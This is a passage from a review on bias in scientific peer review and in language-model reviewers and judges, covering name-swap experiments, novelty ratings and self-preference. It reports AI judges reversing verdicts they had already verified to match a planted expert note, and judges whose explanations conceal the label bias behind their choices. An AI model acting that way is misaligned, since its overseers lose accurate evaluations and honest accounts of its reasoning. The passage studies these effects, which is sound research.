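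This reasoning assumes that expected quality has a similar spread in each group. In a counterexample, a bank applies the same 50% threshold to two groups, one of which has a wider spread. It lends to 38% of that group, with a 67% repayment rate, and to 50% of the other, with a 62% repayment rate. The lower lending rate and higher repayment rate both wrongly indicate that the group with the wider spread faces a higher bar.

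Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, applied the combined test to 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with borderline scores, where area chairs make the decision. At equal reviewer scores, papers without an author from one of the top 25 computer science institutions had acceptance rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than papers with one, depending on the part of the data used. The gap appeared again in 2026.

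ICLR also publishes rejected submissions, so the team could also check whether rejected papers from less prestigious institutions later did better than others with the same scores. They made 27 comparisons by prestige, country and gender, looking at citations, novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared, and found no reliable sign that any group had been held to a higher standard.

The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a higher bar. Within the borderline group, the acceptance rate rose from about 12% to 86% as scores increased by one standard deviation, so a 1.6-percentage-point gap in acceptance corresponds roughly to a bar only 0.02 standard deviations higher. The citation results could rule out only differences larger than about 0.06 standard deviations, so the test could have missed a higher bar even if it explained the whole acceptance gap.

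The best clue to the cause is that the gap occurred mostly among papers whose authors were identifiable from a preprint posted before the decision. Among these papers, those without a top-25 author were 3.4 points less likely to be accepted. Among the rest, the difference was 0.2 points. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so the two sets of papers may differ in other ways. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) also uses preprints as an approximate marker of whether reviewers can see an author's reputation.

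Still, the pattern fits area chairs who recognized the authors and used their institutions as a clue to quality. If the clue was accurate, the marginal papers from both groups would have done equally well, and even a very sensitive outcome test would have found no difference between them. But the area chairs would still have used information that double-blind review is supposed to hide.

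## Name-swap experiments on language-model reviewers

The area chairs at ICLR could use an author's institution as a clue to a paper's quality only if they knew or guessed who had written it. A language model may have picked up similar associations between universities and good research from its training text. Researchers have tested this by giving models identical papers under different names, on a larger scale than would be practical with human reviewers.

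### When a model sees the authors' names

Conferences differed on how much language models should take part in reviewing for their 2026 meetings. AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, produced its own AI reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received a clearly labeled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews cost less than $1 a paper and contained no scores or recommendations. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

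Other conferences allowed models only as assistants. ICML had two policies in 2026. One banned the use of language models in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules they had agreed to. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers to disclose any AI help and submit their own initial assessment. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigned participants' papers to unassisted review or to review with one of two kinds of help from a model.

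These conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so the papers given to a model normally don't include them. A model would get the names if a reviewer for a single-blind journal uploaded a manuscript with its title page, or if the model found a preprint online. AAAI's system had a web search tool, though its instructions restricted references to published work.

### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

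People remember papers they have reviewed, so when Harris and colleagues showed clinicians the same abstracts attributed to a different country, they waited a month between the two ratings and could repeat the test only once. A model accessed through a programming interface processes each request without access to earlier ones unless the software passes on those messages, so a researcher can change one line of the manuscript and request another review thousands of times.

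Howell and colleagues ran a name-swap experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They took ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary journal, and paired each with every combination of 40 invented author names and four real universities. Two of the universities, Harvard and Stanford, are prestigious. The other two, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus, are less prestigious public universities in the same two states, so the comparison does not mix prestige with region. The model answered five prompts, two as an editor and three as a reviewer, 50 times for each combination. It also answered each prompt 50 times for an anonymous version of each paper, bringing the total to 402,500 responses. The team collected the responses between December 2024 and February 2025 and reported them in a paper revised in August 2026.

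Affiliation with the less prestigious universities lowered the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer, so a score of 80 out of 100 would fall to 79.2 or 79.5. It also raised the rate of rejection recommendations from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant increase. Average differences in scores by gender and race were 0.3% or less, and neither had a significant effect on rejections.

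Women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in reviewer scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gender gaps within each pair of universities did not.

Showing any author identity appeared to matter more than which identity was shown. It cut rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, which Howell and colleagues describe as roughly 25% of the average rejection rate. The more natural baseline is the 8.2% rate for the anonymous versions, which makes the cut about a fifth. The figure is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 500 of the 80,500 responses to that prompt were anonymous. The reported standard error groups responses by author name, but the anonymous responses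 have no names to group by. By a rough calculation that treats them as independent, the margin of error could be about 2 points, so the whole effect could be due to chance.

Repetition also can't make up for having few papers, because it gives a precise estimate only of how GPT-4o-mini treats these ten, all of which *PNAS* had already published. The model seldom rejected them, and all its desk rejections were of papers in the biological sciences, so an affiliation had little chance to change a decision. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker submissions, where more decisions are close.

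### What the model associates with a university

To find out where the prestige penalty might come from, Howell and colleagues had another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented people. The prompt gave only a name, a field and a university. The model gave people at less prestigious universities less than 40% as many publications as those at Harvard and Stanford, and about a quarter as many citations. It also gave them tenure much less often, although in reality tenure is more common at universities that do less research.

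In the CVs, the model also gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, a wider gap than among full-time faculty nationally (53.7% and 40.8%). The women had about 17% fewer publications than the men.

These associations could explain why a less prestigious affiliation lowers a score, but the evidence is indirect, since one model wrote the CVs and another judged the papers. The CVs also had large gender and racial gaps that hardly appeared in the reviews, so a model can associate a group with weaker careers without marking down that group's papers much. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers train models to avoid treating people differently by gender or race, but not by university. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

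### Differences that whole-number scores hide

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) covered more papers and more models. They had nine models rate 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which had been accepted. Each model rated every paper under eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked university affiliations, each paired with a male and a female author name. This allowed 256 comparisons between a strong and a weak affiliation for every paper.

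A language model does not produce a score directly. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software chooses one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues called the score the model reached by always choosing the most probable text the hard rating. The soft rating is the average of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, with the written comments held fixed:

soft rating = Σ (score × probability of that score)

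Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the same paper:

| Affiliation | Score of 5 | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 60% | 30% | 6 | 6.2 |
| Weak | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 5.8 |

The hard ratings are equal, although a 7 is three times as likely with the strong affiliation. This difference matters if the software picks scores partly at random, as chatbots often do, or if an organizer ranks papers by soft ratings.

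Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, had the widest gap between hard and soft ratings. Its hard ratings of accepted papers tied in 94.2% of comparisons, but its soft ratings favored the strong university in 68.6% and the weak one in 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues concluded that training models to behave well may hide a preference without removing it.

Rounding alone could produce the same pattern. A small shift in probabilities rarely changes which whole number is most likely, whatever training the model has had. If training were hiding a stronger preference, the strong university should win a larger share of the soft comparisons that don't tie than of the hard ones. For most of the models below, it does not:

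| Model, accepted papers | Ties, hard | Ties, soft | Strong university's share of non-ties, hard | Same share, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94.2% | 4.8% | 74% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 80.5% | 4.9% | 72% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 67.5% | 20.5% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 15.5% | 61% | 67% |

Soft ratings therefore seem to measure much the same preference more finely. With them, even a difference of 0.01 points counts as a win, so a high win rate does not mean a large effect. Comparing a model's soft ratings before and after the training would better test whether the training hides anything.

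Some accept-or-reject decisions did change. QwQ 32B, a Chinese model, moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they carried a strong affiliation and 17.5% when they carried a weak one. It moved 3.2% of accepted papers below the threshold with a strong affiliation and 7.9% with a weak one. Some models' written reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One included the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign," and another treated the University of Lagos as a hint that the authors might lack resources. Such comments also show a weakness in the design. Some of the lower-ranked universities were in Africa, so models may have reacted to the country as well as the rank.

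### Seniority, publications and fame

The author's own record seems to have affected scores more than the university did. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared an author with 100 papers at top venues with one who had none. Each model gave the author with the stronger record a higher rating in at least 20 to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Some small models also rated a senior researcher above an undergraduate in 6 to 15% of comparisons, and several larger ones did so in more than 25%. A publication record is better evidence about an author than an affiliation is, so it should have a bigger effect if models use both as clues to quality. Favoring an author on this basis is still not impartial, whether or not it is bad reasoning.

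Experiments on economics papers gave similar results. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) prepared 27 versions of each of 330 papers: one anonymous, six with different universities, and 20 with different authors, half of them leading economists and half invented people with no academic position. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated papers higher when they carried the name of a top male economist or an elite university than when they were anonymous. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not clearly favor famous authors. The abstract also omits Claude from the models that favored elite universities, but according to the introduction, all four models favored prominent institutions.

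In a separate test on 1,000 anonymous papers, all four models gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. A name can thus affect a model's rating even when the model can get some sense of quality from the text.

### Audits from the second half of 2026

Newer models have replaced most of those in the 2025 studies. The author-reputation experiment with the most recent models is in *Who Pays for Open Review?* (September 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, on 600 submissions to ICLR 2026. Instead of naming the author, the prompt described them as either "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" or a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

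All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol gave higher ratings to the famous author, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average across the four. The scale allowed only even numbers from 0 to 10, so the half-point rise for Opus 5 is equivalent to moving a quarter of the papers up one level. Averaged over all five models, the gap was 0.39 points when they read only the abstract and 0.32 when they read the full main text. If the models had used reputation only to make up for missing evidence, the gap would presumably have shrunk much more when they read the full text.

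The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the study reports an average gap of 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what appears to be the same setup. The description was also a much blunter cue than a name on a title page.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) found no effect of affiliation. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral's scores were just as close together. But both models gave nearly every paper between 7 and 8, including papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 on average. If a paper's quality barely affects a model's score, the lack of an affiliation effect is weak evidence of fairness. The obscure institutions were invented, as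 in Peters and Ceci's experiment, so their names may have given the models little information.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. With an ordinary prompt, the models caught 12.1% of them, and affiliation made no significant difference to that rate. Okike and colleagues found a similar result for famous names in their experiment with human reviewers.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), from November, found that every AI reviewer it tested gave a lower rating when told that the author was an AI. The drop ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review first. Saying that an AI had only helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings.

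### Gender, country and the task

Prestige effects mostly point the same way across models, but gender effects vary in direction. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Mistral Small favored women, especially when the affiliation was the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, where women won 10.1% of the hard comparisons on accepted papers and men won 5.1%. GPT-4o Mini also leaned toward women, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite tended to favor men. Averaging results across such models could make the gender effect look like zero even if each model had one.

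The effect of an author's country may depend on what the model has to decide. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, told five models to act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. One came from a country in the Global North and the other from one in the Global South. The models chose the second person at very different rates:

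| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models mainly responded to national income. They nearly always chose people from countries such as Rwanda and Uganda, but chose people from Qatar or Kuwait much less often, although the study also classed those countries as Global South. When both countries in a pair had the same income, these models showed little or no preference for the Global South. The two small models favored the Global North regardless of income.

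The order of the options also mattered. Llama chose the person listed first in 95% of prompts when that person came from the Global North and in 55% when they came from the Global South. AlDahoul and colleagues reversed the order of every pair, so order doesn't explain the regional preference. The large and small models also differ in training and developer, so size may not be the reason their results differ.

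In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, and the preferences appeared only when the researchers forced a choice. Sharing an article is also a question of need rather than the merit that reviewers judge, so a model could take a poor country as a sign that someone needs help and still take it as a sign that their paper is weak. The access study therefore provides little evidence of how the large models would review papers from those countries.

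### Removing the names

Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding, which means removing names and affiliations from everything the model receives. This is easier to enforce with a model than with a person, because software can delete the title page and the organizer can check what the model was given. They consider blinding more reliable than telling a model to be fair, since other researchers have found that such instructions often reduce bias only superficially.

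However, a model may recognize the paper. Without internet access, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, although the journal published them after the model's training data ended. Preprints and news coverage had already put the titles and authors into that data. Howell and colleagues changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name anyone. A journal that did this to every submission would risk changing what the authors meant.

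Newer models can also identify authors of papers that are not in their training data. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models 120 papers on language processing that had appeared online in October 2026. Among the papers that a detector did not label as AI-written, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46%, and Claude Opus 5.5 of 43%. Blank's referees had about the same success rate with anonymous economics papers.

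Self-citations are one clue to who wrote a paper. Opus 5.5 named an author of 61% of the papers that cited their authors' own work, but also of 30% of those that didn't. After another model rewrote the papers to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate across all 120 fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

In other kinds of text, the models identified familiar writers far more often than unfamiliar ones. If this also holds for papers, blinding will fail most often for authors whose reputations help them, as it does with human reviewers. But Desai and colleagues asked the models to name the author. A model that can do this when asked may not do it when reviewing a paper, or the guess may not affect its score. Researchers could test this by having a model score papers whose authors it can identify, then score versions edited until it no longer can, while checking that the edits did not change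 the papers' quality.

Name-swap experiments may also understate the effect of names when the model recognizes the paper. If a model can identify the real author, a false description of the author may not affect its review. *Who Pays for Open Review?* points out that earlier exposure to a paper affects every version equally. Exposure therefore can't create a spurious difference between versions, but it could still shrink a real one.

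### People and models on the same papers

None of these experiments shows whether replacing a human reviewer with a model would make prestige matter more or less. Testing that would require people and models to judge the same papers under the same randomly assigned names. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers and call such a comparison the natural next step.

*Who Pays for Open Review?* comes closest to comparing models with human reviewers, because it also analyzed the human ratings of more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Ratings rose with the standing of the authors' institutions, and rose more steeply for papers that had appeared as preprints before review began. From the lowest-ranked institutions to the highest, the extra rise for preprinted papers was about 0.06 to 0.19 points, compared with an effect of 0.2 to 0.6 points for most of the models. But the models were told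 the author's reputation outright, while many human reviewers had probably never seen the preprint. If only a third of them knew who the authors were, the effect on those who did would be three times as large. Authors who post preprints also tend to come from more prestigious institutions, so some of the human figure may reflect better papers.

Comparing effect sizes across these studies can be misleading. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, swapping the Nobel laureate's name for the novice's changed human reviewers' rejection rate by about 43 percentage points. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, a change of university changed GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate by half a point. This doesn't mean the model is 80 times fairer, because Huber and colleagues compared two real people with very different records, on a paper that divided its reviewers, while Howell and colleagues compared invented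 people at different universities, on papers that the model almost always liked.

Giving Huber and colleagues' paper to a current model would not settle the question either, because the model may have been trained on text that identifies who wrote it. A fair test needs unpublished papers of borderline quality, preferably from several fields, since most of the model experiments used computer science papers. It should also include a group of people who write their reviews with a model's help, because conferences such as ICML and ICLR allow such help but do not let a model replace the reviewer.

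## Experiments on how AI judges treat novelty, majority opinion and their own output

Researchers have also tested whether AI judges undervalue novel work, follow other people's opinions or favor their own output. Some of these tests resemble the experiments on human reviewers, while others measure something different under the same name.

### Novelty ratings that drift to the middle

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR's reviewers gave each paper a separate novelty rating. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, used those ratings to build the benchmark RINoBench. They kept papers whose reviewers roughly agreed, had a language model condense each into a short research idea, and converted the ratings to a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models then rated 277 of the ideas, given summaries of related work for comparison.

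The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any idea with a score of 1. The best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 score of 17.2 out of 100, which is an average of how well it identified the ideas at each of the five levels. A program that always answered 3 would get 9.6. Its answers would be off by 0.86 points on average, slightly less than GPT-5's 0.93.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same pattern in six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Five of the six failed on every idea that reviewers had scored 1 or 5. This may just be caution, since an unsure judge makes smaller errors on average by guessing near the middle.

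Schopf and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. Across nine open models, the classifier reached macro-F1 scores of 20 to 25, which are still low, and gave more extreme ratings. They concluded that the models contain better information about novelty than their ratings show. But the classifier had an advantage because it had learned from rated examples how ICLR reviewers use the scale. Fine-tuning the models themselves helped less, so examples alone may not explain the whole gain.

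This differs from the novelty penalty at the medical school, where reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores for likely impact. Those reviewers may have recognized the novelty and still expected little impact. RINoBench has models rate only an idea's novelty. A model that rates both a derivative idea and a highly original one as medium has failed to tell them apart, which helps the derivative idea and hurts the original one. To test for a penalty, researchers would need models to score the overall merit of equally good proposals that differ in novelty, which neither study did.

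### One sentence about reviewers

Novelty verdicts can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six models 154 pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated ICLR 2026 paper that reviewers had praised for its originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated the other from the research area alone.

One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.4's verdicts differed between the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs. With ties counted as half right, its accuracy was 95% when the prompt mentioned reviewers and 46% when it didn't.

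The prompt changed the question from which idea is novel to which idea reviewers would call novel. This is not herding, because the prompt never included the reviewers' preference. Even asking which idea reviewers had judged *more* novel reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy to 63%. When both ideas came from human authors, dropping the sentence lowered accuracy much less, from 85% to 78%.

The accuracy figures assume that the generated idea is always less novel. A computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing the source and agreed every time. The number of changed verdicts doesn't depend on this assumption. It shows that the ratings are unreliable, but not that the models are prejudiced against novel work.

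### What most people supposedly prefer

A direct way to test a judge for herding is to tell it which answer other people chose. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated such a test from CALM, a set of bias tests that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Judges compared two answers to each of 439 questions. Some prompts included the statement that 60 to 90% of people believed the worse answer was better.

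A model may change its verdict when given the same prompt twice, so the team subtracted the rate of such changes. After this correction, the claimed majority changed 1% to 6% of verdicts for five models from 2026, compared with 3% for GPT-4o and 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer models are therefore not clearly better than GPT-4o. The claimed majority always backed the worse answer, so every switch toward it from the better answer was a mistake.

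Human reviewers changed their scores after seeing invented scores from colleagues much more often than the AI judges changed their choices. This doesn't mean people conform more, because a reviewer could move a score by a single point, whereas an AI judge had to reverse its choice between two answers.

### Experts and references

An opinion had a much larger effect when it was attributed to an expert who had checked the same work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving a database, and that can run code and inspect the result themselves. The team added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The expert's verdict in the note was the opposite of the one the judge had reached without it.

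The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and task type. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent. In 67% of these harmful reversals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge had already investigated and stated the right conclusion, according to another model's classification of the cases. Deferring to an expert can be sensible, but it is hard to defend when the judge has already checked the facts and found the expert wrong.

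Total accuracy may fall by less than 40%, because the note was right whenever the judge had originally been wrong. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. Similarly, Lane and colleagues found that low scores influence human reviewers more than high ones. In a related test on Sonnet 4.6, a claim had more effect when it came from an expert than when it came from another AI judge. Naming a source without giving its opinion had about as much effect as adding a neutral sentence of the same length.

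Labels saying who wrote an answer can also change an AI judge's verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labeled one answer "expert" and the other "unknown". Swapping the labels shifted 18% of GPT-4o's verdicts toward the answer labeled "expert". When the label was "human" rather than "expert", the shift was 7%. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so reading them would not reveal the bias. By contrast, some AI reviews in the name-swap experiments mentioned the author's university.

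The evidence on references comes from models assessing single claims. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) found that adding a citation, real or invented, made seven models hallucinate more often. The effect was strongest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, which raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited journal hardly mattered, which suggests the models reacted more to the presence of a reference than to its source.

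### Several judges together

Developers sometimes have several models discuss a verdict, hoping that they will correct one another. Seeing others' answers can make a model more accurate or less. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) estimated the probability that models would endorse false statements when answering questions. The average was 14% when the models saw no other answers, 9% when all the answers they saw were correct, 26% when all were wrong, and 40% when the wrong answers also carried an authority label.

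*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate among AI judges significantly amplified most of the tested biases in the first round, with little sign of recovery later. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) offers an explanation based on models of social dynamics. A small initial bias can become a group consensus once the tendency to conform passes a threshold, which depends on the initial bias and on how random the language models' outputs are. Mixing different language models weakened this effect. The effect also appeared when the language models worked as judges.

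Judges that vote without discussion avoid herding, but they may still make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 81.6% under the statistical model used in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). The study found that correlated errors keep majority voting from reliably improving AI judging.

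### A model's own answers

If a model ranks its own answer first, the answer may be the best one. Li faced a similar problem in separating favoritism from better information on NIH panels. With AI judges, researchers can have many models rank the same answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The team compared the rank each answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. Models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average, and all eight did so to some degree:

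| Model | Average rank from all judges | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Places it ranked its own answer above the other judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |

Counting wins would make Claude Opus 5 look the most biased of the three judges toward its own answers, but the other judges also ranked those answers highly. Qwen would appear to show little bias, although it also ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

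This method keeps the answer the same, but it doesn't show that a model favors an answer *because* the model wrote it. A model that prefers thorough answers will presumably both write and reward them. Human reviewers may favor work from their own school of thought in the same way. Two models from the same company also ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, but this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. Physicians have not finished judging the answers, so it is unclear whether a model or its rivals ranked them more accurately.

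In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of math problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 32.9% chance of winning against a correct one, but gave other models' wrong answers a 37.6% chance. Judges often fail to recognize the correct answer to a problem they cannot solve, which can look like favoritism toward their own answers.

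Across all the tests, this comparison removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some remained, especially in larger models. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Most of the models in this study were at least a year old, so current ones may behave differently.

### Being told whose work it is

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, they showed no general preference for their own selections. This result adjusts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excludes two judges that gave nearly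 everything the same scores.

The team then labeled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. The average difference was about 0.4 points, whichever model had actually made the selection.

In the medical study, however, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A model may recognize an answer as its own less easily from a product name than from the words "your own". Product names also carry reputations, which could offset the effect. Self-preference here cannot depend mainly on labels, because it was strong without them. The models may have responded to style, or to a shared idea of what a good answer contains.

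### Agreement with a model's own beliefs

Brown and colleagues call the effect of the false expert note confirmation bias, but the opinion came from the note rather than from the judge's own beliefs. Their result is better evidence of deference to authority.

Roytburg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether judges favor responses that agree with their own answer. As a check, they repeated their comparison using only responses from other models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. If judges strongly favored any response that matched their own answer, these responses would have done better than other wrong ones, and the remaining self-preference would have shrunk. The results were similar to the main analysis but less precise, so they are only a weak sign that agreement matters little.

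None of these studies tested for confirmation bias as directly as Mahoney did with human reviewers. Researchers could ask a model a disputed question several times to check that its answer is stable, then have it review two versions of a study with identical methods, one supporting that answer and one contradicting it. Both versions should also contain the same obvious error, as Mahoney's did, because lower confidence in a surprising result could be reasonable for a model, as it could for a person.

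## Studies of the people who rate AI output

Developers train some AI judges on people's choices and check others against them, so human raters' biases can carry over to the judges.

### Choosing between two answers

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. The question is how a model's size affects its performance in different languages when it looks up documents before answering. One answer opens by calling this a subject of ongoing study, while the other opens by concluding that larger models generally do better, with diminishing returns. Both cite papers.

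Rating AI output usually takes minutes, while a peer review can take many hours. The rater normally doesn't know which model wrote which answer, so a famous name can't influence the choice. Some raters are researchers, but many are crowdworkers or ordinary users of a public website, and few have to defend their choice in writing.

A reviewer's verdict affects one paper, whereas developers use raters' choices to train language models. They first use the choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to answers raters are more likely to pick. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can spread a bias in the raters' choices to answers that no rater saw.

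### Confidence, citations and layout

Raters who can't see an author's name may take a confident tone or a list of references as a sign of quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators were less likely to notice factual errors and inconsistencies in more assertive answers. The experiment varied assertiveness by changing the models' instructions, which affected more than the tone. For example, asking for less assertive answers raised the rate of refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%.

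Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, keeping the text the same and randomly varying what accompanied it. References increased trust, and invalid or invented references increased it as much as real ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. Highlighting low-confidence passages reduced trust, even when high-confidence passages were highlighted too. Training a model on these ratings would reward it for not showing uncertainty. However, participants rated their trust in a single result, while people who rate AI output usually compare two.

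People who compare AI answers also seem to prefer those with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who had asked a question and seen answers from two anonymous models. When two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more cited sources had a 55% chance of winning. In a subset of about 800 conversations, citations that were irrelevant to the claim were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

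Researchers seem less impressed by the number of citations. Hou and colleagues analyzed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while more varied sources raised it by 1.8 points. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant, so an additional citation would often repeat a source the answer had already cited. The researchers' expertise may explain the rest of the difference, but the questions and models also differed.

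The evidence on layout is weaker. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that clear, distinct sections were among the strongest predictors of preference in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, but well-organized answers may also have better content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted text with plain prose of the same content. Agreement between the human annotators was 0.53, barely above chance, so they had no clear shared preference. Four of five AI judges favored the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more than people did. The study used only 30 pairs, so it could easily have missed a modest human preference.

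### The same text with a human or AI label

Experimenters can change whether a text is labeled as written by a person or an AI, much as others changed the author's name on a manuscript. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues found that raters could not tell unlabeled human and AI texts apart, but favored texts labeled as human by a preference score of over 30%.

The largest set of experiments found a smaller effect. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans* puts the average drop at 6.2%. According to the business school Michigan Ross, the team ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, so attitudes may have changed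 since.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) had 254 participants rate very short stories and found no average difference in ratings between labels, although participants thought the stories labeled as human had taken much longer to write. With about 85 people per condition, the margin of error would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a small penalty from the label.

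*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small effect. Forty people without medical training rated how much they trusted answers to health questions. They gave the same answers an average of 3.80 out of 5 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Yet they gave higher ratings to answers that GPT-4o had actually written than to those by health professionals (3.85 against 3.62). The study did not include doctors, who might rely less on the label because they can judge the medicine themselves.

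Authorship labels probably matter little for ordinary preference data, because raters usually know that an AI wrote both answers. They matter more when researchers compare AI writing with human writing, because raters could score the AI text lower when it is labeled, even if it is better.

### A preference for familiar text

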